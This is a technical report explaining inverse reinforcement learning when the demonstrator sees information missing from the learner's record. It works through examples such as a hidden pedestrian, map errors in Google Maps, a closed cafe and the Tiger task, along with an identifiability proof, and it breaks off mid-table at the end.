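# Inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrator sees what the learner does not

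## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and who sees what

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to how much the agent values each state and action, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Most of the literature calls the observed agent the expert, but "demonstrator" is more neutral, since the agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. The learner is the algorithm or analyst that infers the reward function. The record is all the information the learner has about an episode, usually a sequence of visible states and actions.

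Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had two uses in mind: acquiring a skill from someone who already has it, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Helicopter control became a well-known case of the first. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), researchers inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features and used the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published real-world application they know of, which uses trip data from Google Maps. Its developers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

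The usual reason for inferring a reward instead of copying the behaviour is that rewards transfer better. A small change in the environment can make a copied rule of behaviour useless, while the reward function behind it still applies, and the learner can compute new behaviour from it. Mistakes in the reward function also carry over to situations where nobody recorded any behaviour.

Such mistakes can arise when the demonstrator acts on information that is missing from the learner's record. For example, a driver may brake for a pedestrian who is outside the camera's view, and the learner may then attribute the braking to the driver's preferences rather than to what the driver saw.

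### Decision processes and policies

The standard model of a demonstrator is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for acting that assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each action.

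To compare actions, the agent needs their long-run worth as well as their immediate reward. The quantity Q(s, a) supplies it:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the highest Q available in s′. So Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally from then on. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest Q.

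A Markov decision process (MDP) allows any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do, but none about which state the agent is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the agent in an MDP as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities". This assumption is harmless for a chess program but strong for a driver or a nurse.

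### From behaviour back to reward

In an IRL problem, the learner has every part of the MDP except the reward function R, along with the demonstrator's policy or a sample of its behaviour. Ng and Russell showed that a reward function makes a given policy optimal exactly when, in every state, following the policy is worth at least as much as taking any other action and then returning to the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) restates this condition. When the transitions are known, the condition gives a system of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Infinitely many reward functions satisfy it, including the one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added a rule that favours rewards under which the observed policy is better than the alternatives by as much as possible.

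A different response is to keep all the candidates and attach probabilities to them. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior distribution over reward functions and update it on the demonstrator's actions by Bayes' theorem:

P(R | record) ∝ P(record | R) × P(R)

The middle term, the likelihood, needs a model of how a demonstrator with reward R would act. Perfect optimality is a poor choice, since a single slip would rule out the true reward. The common choice is the softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

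P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available to the demonstrator in state s. The parameter α represents the learner's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to pick good actions. When α is zero, every action is equally likely, and as α grows, the probability of choosing an optimal action approaches one. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling α, so the learner has to fix the scale of one of them. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time, which lets the learner multiply the probabilities of the separate choices.

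For example, a walker can take a short path or a long one, and the learner is considering two reward functions. The first gives the short path one more unit of reward than the long path, while the second rewards both equally. With α = 1, the walker takes the short path with probability 0.731 under the first function and 0.5 under the second. The learner initially assigns each function a probability of 0.5, then sees the walker take the short path five times in a row. The likelihood of these choices is 0.731⁵, or about 0.209, under the first function and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, under the second, so the probability of the first function rises from 0.5 to about 0.87.

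The prior matters when there is little data. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the learner has no prior information about the reward, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have little reward. With a Laplacian prior and a fully specified optimal policy, the most probable reward function is the one Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns, so that algorithm is a special case of the Bayesian method.

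The softmax rule also has a second derivation, from econometrics. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who study dynamic discrete choice, meaning repeated choices among a few options by people who look ahead, assume each action carries an extra bit of reward that the chooser sees and the analyst does not. The chooser always takes the best action, but the choices look random to the analyst, who can't see the extra rewards. If these rewards follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value, distribution), the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax ones. In IRL the formula more often comes from a bonus for entropy, which amounts to a taste for randomness. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why a person should have such a taste.

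On the economists' reading, then, the standard likelihood already contains a private observation: something the demonstrator perceived and acted on that is missing from the record. This unseen factor affects only the immediate reward of an action, has no influence on the next state, and is drawn afresh at every step from a distribution that depends only on the visible state. Ice on the long path, visible to the walker but not to the camera, breaks these conditions because it is still there on the next walk and changes what a step on that path may lead to, so a learner using the softmax rule makes no allowance for private facts of this kind.

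Even when the demonstrator and the learner both see everything, different rewards can produce the same policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case of a constant reward, under which all behaviour is optimal. More generally, adding γ Σ T(s, a, s′) h(s′) − h(s) to any reward, for any function h of the state, leaves the demonstrator's choices unchanged. This is potential-based shaping, and adding the same constant to every reward is the special case in which h is constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that, for softmax choice with known transitions and discount factor, behaviour determines the reward up to a shaping term of this form. Private observations add a further ambiguity about what the demonstrator knew as well as what the demonstrator valued.

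### Acting on a belief

To represent an agent's knowledge, the model has to separate the state of the world from the agent's evidence about it. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) does this by adding to an MDP a set of signals z that the agent can receive and an observation model O(s′, a, z), which gives the probability of receiving signal z after taking action a and arriving in state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to the robot's sensors.

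Such an agent cannot choose by state, because it does not know the state. It could choose by its whole history of actions and signals, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. The way out is the belief, written b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state. After taking action a and receiving signal z, the agent replaces b with a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(z | b, a)

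The sum over all states s the agent might have been in gives the probability that it ended up in s′, before the signal is taken into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, z) gives more weight to states in which that signal was likely. Dividing by P(z | b, a), the overall probability of the signal, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal and looks different from the other squares, which all look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. At the start the agent knows only that it is not at the goal, so squares 1, 2 and 4 each have probability one third. It moves east. The prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent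 does not see the goal, so the probability of square 3 drops to zero, and dividing the rest by 0.667 gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, although its surroundings have looked the same throughout.

An agent needs to track how probable each state is, not only which is most likely, because its uncertainty affects what it should do. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.736 to one square may have good reason to check before committing itself, while an agent that is certain has none. A POMDP does not treat checking as a separate kind of action. Every action can both change the world and provide information, and the optimal policy weighs both effects together, so a pause or a detour may be worthwhile for what it reveals.

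The belief is also what turns the problem back into a familiar one. Once the agent has computed its belief correctly, its past actions and signals tell it nothing more about the present state. The next belief then depends only on the current belief, the action and the signal that happens to arrive, and the current belief and action fix the probability of each signal. Beliefs therefore have the Markov property. The expected immediate reward of an action is likewise a function of the belief: it is the average of R(s, a), weighted by b(s). With states replaced by beliefs, all the parts of an MDP are in place, and the value of a belief satisfies an equation of the same form as before:

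V(b) = max over a of { Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(z | b, a) V(b′) }

The first sum runs over states and the second over signals, each of which leads to its own b′. The problem becomes larger because the corridor has four states but a continuum of beliefs. POMDPs are hard enough to solve exactly that the algorithms for such demonstrators rely on approximation.

The softmax rule still applies in IRL, with Q(b, a) in place of Q(s, a), so the demonstrator tends to choose the action that is best given its belief. To use the rule, the learner needs to compute that belief from the demonstrator's starting belief, its observation model and the signals it received.

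### Four arrangements of who sees what

The first formulation of the problem assumed that the learner has access to the agent's sensory inputs. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, listed three givens, which Choi and Kim quote: measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances; "measurements of the sensory inputs to the agent"; and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

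The second item on Russell's list, the agent's sensory inputs, soon dropped out of the problem statement. Ramachandran and Amir repeat the list and in the next sentence restate the problem for an MDP, as finding the reward from the agent's policy and the dynamics of the states. This is correct within an MDP, because the agent perceives the state and a record of states is therefore also a record of sensory inputs. Outside an MDP, the recorded states may describe the world well enough without showing what the agent perceived. Choi and Kim observed in 2011 that most existing algorithms assumed an MDP, and so an "omniscient agent". In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) still described full observation by the expert as the usual premise.

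Dropping that premise can mean several things, which are easy to confuse because the literature files most of them under "partial observability".

| Arrangement | What the demonstrator sees | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared full view | The whole state | The whole state and all actions |
| Limited demonstrator | Signals about part of the state | The same signals and all actions |
| Private observation | Something that is missing from the record | The visible state and all actions |
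| Blocked view of the demonstrator | The whole state | Only some of the demonstrator's states and actions |

Choi and Kim study the case of the limited demonstrator. They give the learner either the demonstrator's policy or a full list of its actions and observations, from which the learner can rebuild the demonstrator's belief at every step. The learner therefore knows how limited the demonstrator's information is. Osa and colleagues note that a demonstrator with a partial view can behave suboptimally. To an onlooker who sees the whole state, a sensible search for a lost object looks like aimless wandering, but a learner that has the demonstrator's observations can recognise it as a search.

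A blocked view is a different difficulty, because part of the behaviour itself is missing and the learner generally knows that it is missing. Arora and Doshi describe a robot that has to slip past two others patrolling a set of hallways, and that first tries to learn the patrollers' rewards from the parts of their routes it can see. The patrollers know where they are, but when one goes round a corner, the robot has a gap in that route until the patroller comes back. In another of their examples, a robot watches a human co-worker pick fruit and cannot tell how much force the worker applies, which usually differs between ripe and unripe fruit.

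When a demonstrator responds to something the learner cannot see, the record of the demonstrator's movements can look complete even though the reason for them is missing. Osa and colleagues give the example of a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot learner does not observe. The robot learns to make the same detour even when there is no obstacle. A learner that infers rewards would make a similar mistake by concluding that the person dislikes the straight route.

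The rest of this report covers cases where the demonstrator sees something that the learner does not. The demonstrator's own information is usually incomplete too. For example, a cyclist who hears an engine beyond a blind bend has not seen the car and cannot be sure which way it is going. A learner that does not hear the engine lacks both the sound and the belief that the cyclist formed from it.

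In the corridor example, suppose the record includes only the agent's single move east from its uncertain start, not what the agent then saw. With probability one third, the agent saw the goal and now knows its own position. With probability two thirds, it saw nothing and believes it is equally likely to be in square 2 or square 4, with a small chance of being in square 1. The learner does not know which belief the agent holds, and the same next move may point to a different reward under each.

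## Worked cases in which information is mistaken for preference

### The driver and the hidden pedestrian

A driver passes the same parked van every morning. On 10% of passes, a pedestrian behind the van is about to step into the road. The driver can see through the van's windows and brakes only when there is a pedestrian. Braking reduces the driver's reward by 1 unit, for lost time and discomfort, and a collision would reduce it by 20. When there is a pedestrian, braking always prevents a collision and driving on always causes one. The collision penalty is far too low to be realistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and a higher penalty would only make the loss from the learner's mistake larger.

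The learner's record holds the car's position and speed. This is enough to tell whether the driver braked, but the camera cannot see behind the van. Each pass is a single decision with no later consequences, so the value Q of an action is just its immediate reward. The learner fixes the reward of driving on at zero, sets α to 1, and looks for the reward r of braking that best fits the recorded frequency:

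exp(r) / (exp(r) + 1) = 0.1, so r = ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2

On this account, the driver dislikes braking by 2.2 units and brakes on one pass in ten because softmax choice allows some randomness. The sign is correct, since braking does cost the driver something, but the size depends on how often a pedestrian is there, not on that cost. With pedestrians on 5% of passes, the estimate would be −2.9. With α at 2.2 and pedestrians on 10% of passes, it would be −1, which matches the true cost only by coincidence.

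The driver avoids every collision, so the record contains none, and in a model of the road based on that record no action leads to one. The learner can therefore assign any penalty to a collision without changing the fit, and its estimate of the penalty stays at the prior.

Now suppose an automated car has the same view as the camera. It cannot see the pedestrian, so it has to treat all passes alike. The table gives the expected loss per pass, measured by the driver's true rewards.

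| Who is driving | Loss from braking | Loss from collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver, who sees the pedestrian | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A blind car with the true reward function, which always brakes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A blind car that brakes at random on 10% of passes | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 | 1.9 |
| A blind car that maximises the inferred reward and never brakes | 0 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 2 |

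With the true reward function, the blind car has a certain loss of 1 if it brakes and an expected loss of 2 if it drives on, so it brakes every time. It does worse than the driver because it cannot see, and no reward function can make up for that. The other two blind cars lose about twice as much as they need to. The car that copies the driver's braking frequency does slightly better than the one that maximises the inferred reward, although the usual argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer better than copied behaviour.

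The result does not depend on the figure of 10%. If a pedestrian is there on a fraction p of passes, a blind car with the true rewards should brake when 20p is more than 1, or when p is above 5%. The inferred reward favours braking only when the driver brakes on more than half of all passes, so a car that maximises it drives on when it should brake for any p between 5% and 50%. The worst case is just below 50%, where this car loses almost 10 per pass and a car that always brakes loses 1.

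Knowing more about the road does not solve the problem either. Suppose the learner knows from a survey that a pedestrian is behind the van on 10% of passes, and knows that braking carries a penalty of 1, but assumes that the driver, like the camera, cannot see behind the van. If the penalty for a collision is C, braking is better than driving on by 0.1C − 1. Setting this equal to −2.2 gives a C of about −12, so the driver would seem to enjoy collisions. A higher α gives a less absurd answer, since the general solution is C = 10 × (1 − 2.2/α), but the result is always below 10. A car that cannot see behind the van should brake only if C is above 10, so this learner's car never brakes, whatever the value of α. The learner does not know that the driver could tell, on each pass, whether anyone was there.

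If the record included the pedestrian, it would show that the driver brakes exactly when someone is there. The learner could then infer that braking carries a penalty and a collision carries a larger one. It still could not tell whether the collision penalty is 2 or 2,000, because a driver with a clear view never has to choose between a guaranteed penalty and the risk of a larger one. The blind car does face that choice, and the right decision depends on whether the collision penalty is more than ten times the braking penalty. Adding the missing observation would therefore correct the explanation of the braking but would not supply all the numbers that another car needs.

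Recordings of real traffic have gaps of this kind. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a drone filming a highway from above. The human driver responds to the tail light of the car in front, but the aerial data do not include the tail light, so a learner sees the driver slow down without seeing the signal that prompted it.

### The bus stop

The same driver also passes a bus stop, where people step out from behind the bus on 60% of passes, and the bus hides them from the camera. The costs are the same as before, and the driver again brakes only when someone is there. The learner's estimate is now ln(0.6/0.4), or about +0.41, so the learner infers that the driver likes braking at the bus stop.

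A learner that uses a single value for braking cannot fit the driver's behavior at both places. If the driver passes each place equally often, he brakes on 35% of passes overall, so the learner estimates a value of −0.62 and predicts wrongly at both the van and the bus stop. The natural fix is to let the reward depend on position, which is already in the record. The learner then fits both places exactly by inferring that the driver dislikes braking at the van and likes it at the bus stop. In general, the more freely a reward function can vary from place to place, the more hidden facts about those places it can encode as preferences.

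The mistake at the bus stop does no harm at first. A blind car that maximises the inferred reward brakes there on every pass, as it should under the true rewards.

Then the council puts up a barrier that keeps people out of the road, so the driver stops braking. The learner still predicts braking on 60% of passes, because the inferred reward depends only on the car's position and speed, which are the same as before. The blind car still brakes every time and loses 1 per pass, while the driver now loses nothing. Showing the learner the barrier would not change its prediction, since someone who enjoys braking at a bus stop would still enjoy it with a barrier there. A learner with the true rewards and a correct account of what the driver sees would predict the change before the driver's first pass after the barrier goes up.

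### Missing facts in a road map

The Google Maps system described earlier has a reward term for every road segment, and its developers found that these terms tend to reflect errors in the map. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a segment of the best route in Nottingham that the map marked as private property because there is a gate across it, so the routing system penalized it heavily. Drivers knew that the gate is never closed and went through, and the learner gave the segment a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map wrongly showed a road as drivable where there is a row of flexible posts. Drivers used the proper drive-through lane instead, and the learner gave the segment with the posts a large negative reward.

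The reward on that piece of road in Nottingham reflects the fact that the gate is open, which the drivers could see but the map didn't show. It doesn't mean that anyone there especially likes the road. The developers chose the Spokane case, and a similar one in Syracuse, by looking for the largest segment rewards in each region. In both places, the large reward reflected a fault in the data.

The substitution works well for recommending routes. In a test covering nine cities, a neural network that used only general road features matched the driver's exact route on 46.3% of trips, and adding the segment terms raised this to 50.3%. The developers do not report how much of the gain comes from map errors and how much from real preferences, and the distinction may matter little to a navigation service while the gates stay as they are. If the owner of the Nottingham gate began to lock it, however,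 the positive reward would keep sending drivers there until enough new trips had accumulated to correct the reward. In Syracuse the segment is occasionally closed, so no single reward can be right every day.

The evaluation was not designed to detect this. The developers split two weeks of trips by date, using one half for training and the other for testing. A gate that is open in the first week will usually be open in the second, so a reward that reflects the open gate can do as well on the test as one that reflects a real preference. The developers also found that a reward model trained on one region did worse in others. They took this as a sign of local preferences, but local conditions missing from the map could produce the same drop. They acknowledge that the system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, and attribute this to the quality of the recorded routes.

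### Crediting the demonstrator with too much knowledge

In the cases so far, the demonstrator has known more than the learner assumed. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about IRL as a way of learning human values, point out that people may also know less than the learner assumes. The learner may then infer that they do not value something when they only lacked the information they needed to get it.

In one example, a person walks from home to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge cannot explain the trip by a wish for a drink, because the person would have known the cafe was closed. It instead infers some other preference, such as a liking for walks.

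Suppose that a drink has a reward of 5, the walk has a reward of −1, and the person thinks the cafe is open on four days out of five. The expected reward of setting out is then 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3. The learner's record includes the opening hours, and the learner assumes that the person knows them too. It considers whether the person is a drinker with these rewards or a walker who does not care about the cafe and gets a net reward of 1 from the outing. For a drinker who knows that the cafe is closed, the trip has a reward of −1, and softmax choice with α = 1 gives it a probability of 0.27. For a walker, the probability is 0.73. If the learner starts with equal probabilities for the drinker and the walker, a single trip to the closed cafe raises the probability of the walker to 73%.

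More data help only if the right explanation is among the candidates. Suppose the person sets out on ten days, and the cafe is open on eight of them and closed on two. The likelihood of these trips is 0.063 for a drinker who knows the hours and 0.044 for a walker, so the trips do little to distinguish the two. For a drinker who does not know the hours it is 0.62, roughly 10 to 14 times as high, but a learner that assumes full knowledge does not have this explanation among its candidates. The choice of explanation matters because a message saying that the cafe has closed would keep the drinker at home but make no difference to the walker.

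The learner had no record of the pedestrian in the earlier case, but here it has the opening hours and wrongly assumes that the person knows them too. The learner can check whether the person's trips depend on the hours. If they do not, the person may not know the hours, but someone who goes only for the walk would also ignore them.

Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may falsely believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the drug for its side effects. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge can consider only the last explanation. Yet a person with the false belief wants to get better and would presumably stop taking the drug after hearing the evidence, and a person who picked up the wrong pill never wanted the drug.

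In a third example, someone keeps forgetting login passwords and has to reset them. A learner that watches the key-presses may infer that the person's goal is to reset passwords. Replacing the MDP with a POMDP would fix the cafe example but not easily this one, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others, while an agent in a POMDP forgets nothing relevant to its belief.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured the effect of a related mistake in simulation. Their demonstrator moved around a grid of 25 squares, of which one was a hole and two carried rewards. It started without knowing the value of its moves and improved by trial and error. The learner initially gave each of 25 candidate reward functions a probability of 4%. When it wrongly assumed that the demonstrator's policy was fixed from the start, the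 probability it gave the true reward function was only marginally above 4% after 181 recorded trajectories. The earliest trajectories misled it most, and later ones were more useful because the demonstrator was behaving more as the learner expected. A learner that modelled the demonstrator as learning did well in most cases, even when it had the details of the learning process wrong.

Giles and Chan also found that a demonstrator with less knowledge can reveal more about its preferences. In their simplest example, each of two actions leads to an apple or a banana. Someone who knows that both actions are equally likely to give either fruit has no reason to prefer one action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A newcomer who tries one action, gets a banana and then switches to the other has shown a preference for apples. The learner can use this evidence only if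 it accounts for the newcomer's ignorance.

### The Tiger task

The Tiger task is a small test problem in planning under uncertainty. We can use it to calculate exactly what happens when a learner assumes the demonstrator knows more than it does. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman used the task in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* to illustrate actions whose only purpose is to gain information.

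An agent stands in front of two doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, and at first both arrangements are equally likely. Opening the safe door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The discount factor is 0.75, as in Choi and Kim. In the published task, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. For simplicity, the episode here ends when the agent opens a door.

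The agent updates its belief by Bayes' theorem after each sound. Two sounds from opposite sides cancel, so the belief depends only on how many more sounds came from one side than the other. After two sounds from the left and none from the right, for example, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.970.

| Extra sounds on one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
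|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After a single sound, opening a door would lose 6.5 on average, so the agent should listen again. After two agreeing sounds, it should open a door, because opening is worth 6.7 and listening again would be worth at most −1 + 0.75 × 10 = 6.5, even if a third sound removed all doubt. The best plan is therefore to listen until one side is two sounds ahead. Kaelbling and colleagues reach the same rule for the repeating version of the task.

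Suppose a learner sees the agent's actions and the tiger's position but not the sounds, and assumes that the agent knows where the tiger is. Such an agent could open the safe door at once and collect 10. If it listens first and then opens, it gets L + 0.75 × 10, where L is the reward for listening. Listening first is at least as good as opening at once only if L is 2.5 or more. The true value of L is −1, so the learner wrongly infers that the agent likes listening.

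This still does not explain why the agent ever opens a door. If L is above 2.5, the same comparison favours listening at every later step too. If L is exactly 2.5, the agent is indifferent throughout, so the reward does not explain why it opens a door after two sounds rather than one or seven. No value of L makes listening twice and then opening a door the single best plan for an agent that knows where the tiger is. In the repeating version, L would have to rise to 10, because an agent that always knew the tiger's position could collect 10 at every step.

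A softmax choice model hides the difficulty by treating the opening of a door as noise. An agent that follows the best plan listens 2.7 times on average before it opens a door. With α at 1, the learner can match this average by setting L to about 2.75, which makes the agent listen on 73% of steps. But the learner's model then predicts the same chance of opening a door at every step, whereas the real agent never opens one at the first or second step and only does so after an even number of sounds. A learner that checked the order of the actions could discover that its model was wrong.

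A learner that also estimates α may infer that the demonstrator is erratic. This happened in a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, although the cause was procrastination rather than missing information. Their simulated agent, Alice, has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. After she has waited six days, a learner that assumes optimal choice with some noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to its starting point.

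The learner also misestimates the reward for opening the tiger's door. After two agreeing sounds, the agent still opens that door about 3% of the time, or once for every 32 times it opens the safe one. The learner assumes the agent knows where the tiger is and opens that door by choice, so it infers only a small difference in reward between the doors. With α at 1, the inferred difference is ln(32), or about 3.5, while the true difference is 110. If the safe door is worth 10, the learner concludes that the tiger's door is worth about 6.5.

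A machine that maximised the reward for listening would never open a door. Under the true rewards, it would lose 1 at every step, for a discounted total of −4, while the demonstrator's plan is worth about +1.2.

Choi and Kim give a comparable figure for the repeating version, where the best plan is worth 1.93. They consider a reward function that is correct except that listening brings +3.05. The best plan under this function is worth only 1.02 by the true rewards. Their own method, which has the right observation model, produced a reward function that does not reward listening, and the best plan under it is worth the full 1.93. Yet the numbers in this function are further from the true rewards overall than those in the function with +3.05, so comparing two reward functions number by number is a poor guide to how well a machine would act on them.

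How much the agent listens does contain information about its rewards. Cassandra and colleagues found that as the tiger becomes less dangerous, the best plan drops to a single listen and then to none. But the amount of listening also depends on how well the agent hears. Kaelbling and colleagues found that when a sound is right only 65% of the time, the agent opens a door only after hearing five more sounds from one side than from the other. It then listens about 15 times on average instead of 2.7. A learner that assumes the agent knows where the tiger is would conclude that the agent likes listening more, and would raise L to about 3.2. A learner that knows the sounds are informative but not how reliable they are could mistake poor hearing for fear of the tiger.

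### Good fits and failed predictions

The learner's model predicts braking on 10% of passes by the parked van, which matches how often the driver brakes. No model that uses only position and speed could predict better, because those data don't distinguish passes with a pedestrian from the rest. More passes would only make the estimate of −2.2 more precise.

Writing h for the hidden fact shows what the learner is fitting:

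P(brake | record) = Σ P(h | record) × P(brake | h, record)

The sum runs over the possible values of h, here a pedestrian or none. The first factor is how often each situation occurs given what the record shows, and it depends on the street. The second is how the driver responds to each situation, and it depends on the driver's preferences. Softmax IRL fits the left-hand side as if it depended only on preferences. This doesn't harm predictions as long as the first factor stays the same. But if a school opens nearby and a pedestrian is behind the van on 30% of passes, the driver will brake on 30% of them, while the learner will still predict 10%. The same problem arises when a learner has only hospital records and the doctor responds to how ill a patient looks, which the records leave out.

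In the cafe example, the hidden fact is what the person believes about the opening hours. A message about the hours can change how that belief relates to the recorded hours without changing the person's taste for coffee.

Testing on held-out data does not expose the error if that data comes from the same circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models the person as enjoying boring work predicts the right action 99% of the time. If a shortcut to the goal becomes available, the learner wrongly predicts that the person will ignore it and keep working. Their example concerns a long-term plan, but the test fails in the same way when the hidden factor is the demonstrator's information.

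They add that a learner with the right idea can score worse than one with the wrong idea. A learner that understands the goal would be right on all 100 days, but small errors about the plan could bring its accuracy below 99%. Similarly, in the driver example, a learner that modelled the hidden pedestrian correctly but put the frequency at 15% would predict braking less accurately than the one that attributes everything to a dislike of braking. Choosing between these two learners by their fit to the record would select the wrong one.

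*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that machines that copy an expert's actions can perform worse when given more information, both in simulated control tasks and in realistic driving settings. The machine may rely on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. For example, if a camera films the car many times a second, a falling speed is an excellent predictor that the driver will still be braking a moment later. A car that learned this rule would keep braking once it had started, but the rule would not make it start. De Haan and colleagues propose intervening, either by acting in the environment or by questioning the expert, to find out which factors the expert responds to.

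Sometimes a change in circumstances provides the test without any intervention. If the driver braked on 60% of passes because of a preference for braking at the bus stop, the chance of five passes in a row without braking would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Five such passes after the barrier goes up would therefore be strong evidence against that preference. However, a learner that allows rewards to change over time could still explain everything by preferences, concluding that the driver used to like braking there and no longer does. Proofs of the general ambiguity show that similar explanations are available in many other settings.

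## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal both rewards and observations

### Two explanations that fit any record

Any record of visible states and actions can be explained either by what the demonstrator saw or by preferences alone. To prove this, suppose each choice is a single decision with no later consequences. Suppose also that the learner has unlimited data, so it knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action a in a visible state s, a frequency written π(a | s).

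For the explanation based on observations, choose any reward function that depends on the visible state, the action and some hidden state. The only condition is that each action the demonstrator uses must be the single best action in at least one hidden state. Pick one such hidden state for each action and call it h(a). Now suppose that h(a) occurs with probability π(a | s), that no other hidden state occurs, and that the demonstrator always sees which one it is. A perfectly rational demonstrator takes action a exactly when h(a) occurs, so

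P(a | s) = P(h(a) | s) = π(a | s)

The reward function fits perfectly, although the data played almost no part in choosing it.

The explanation based on preferences has no hidden states. The demonstrator follows the softmax rule with α = 1, and the reward for each action is the logarithm of its frequency, R(s, a) = ln π(a | s). The exponential undoes the logarithm, and the frequencies add up to one:

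P(a | s) = exp(ln π(a | s)) / Σ exp(ln π(a′ | s)) = π(a | s)

The two explanations are observationally equivalent: they predict exactly the same record, so more data of the same kind cannot favour either. This holds even if the record shows a pattern, such as more braking during school hours, because the learner can add the time of day to the visible state and the proof applies again.

For the driver who brakes on 10% of passes by the parked van, the logarithmic rewards are −2.3 for braking and −0.1 for driving on. The difference is the 2.2 units that the learner found earlier. A hidden pedestrian also explains the record, whether the collision penalty is 2, 20 or 2,000. So does a driver who gets a reward of 1 from braking but has another car close behind on 90% of passes, when braking carries a penalty of 5. The record therefore does not show whether the driver likes or dislikes braking.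 For a rational driver, it rules out only reward functions under which one of the observed actions is never the best choice.

Both explanations extend to sequences of decisions. The hidden-state explanation still works if a new hidden state arises at each step and has no effect on the next visible state. "Best" then means having the highest long-run value Q. For the logarithmic reward, Rawat and Rust use a softmax model in which the agent expects its future choices to follow the softmax rule too. The value of a state is then ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)). With logarithmic rewards, this value is ln 1, or zero, in every state, so the future adds nothing to the value of any action.

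The logarithmic reward in effect includes the value of what follows each action. If drivers take a slip road because it leads to a motorway, the reward for the slip road itself will be high, and it will stay high after the motorway closes. Rawat and Rust call this reward a trivial estimator. It fits the behaviour perfectly but differs from the true reward by the future value of each action in the old environment.

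### Beliefs and stakes

In the proof, the demonstrator knows the hidden state for certain. If the demonstrator is unsure about it, there is a further ambiguity, because thinking that a small danger is likely can lead to the same choice as thinking that a large danger is possible but unlikely.

Suppose the driver cannot see behind the van either, and braking carries a penalty of 1. One driver might think there is a 10% chance of a pedestrian and put the penalty for a collision at 20. Another might think the chance is 50% and put the penalty at 4. The expected penalty for driving on is 2 in both cases, so both drivers brake. Under the softmax rule with α = 1, both brake with probability 0.73. Observing them with a higher or lower penalty for braking doesn't help to tell them apart, since both prefer to brake whenever that penalty is less than 2.

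The two drivers behave differently once the pedestrian is in plain view and it is too late to brake. Suppose only swerving can avoid a collision, and swerving carries a penalty of 10.

| | 10% belief, collision costs 20 | 50% belief, collision costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
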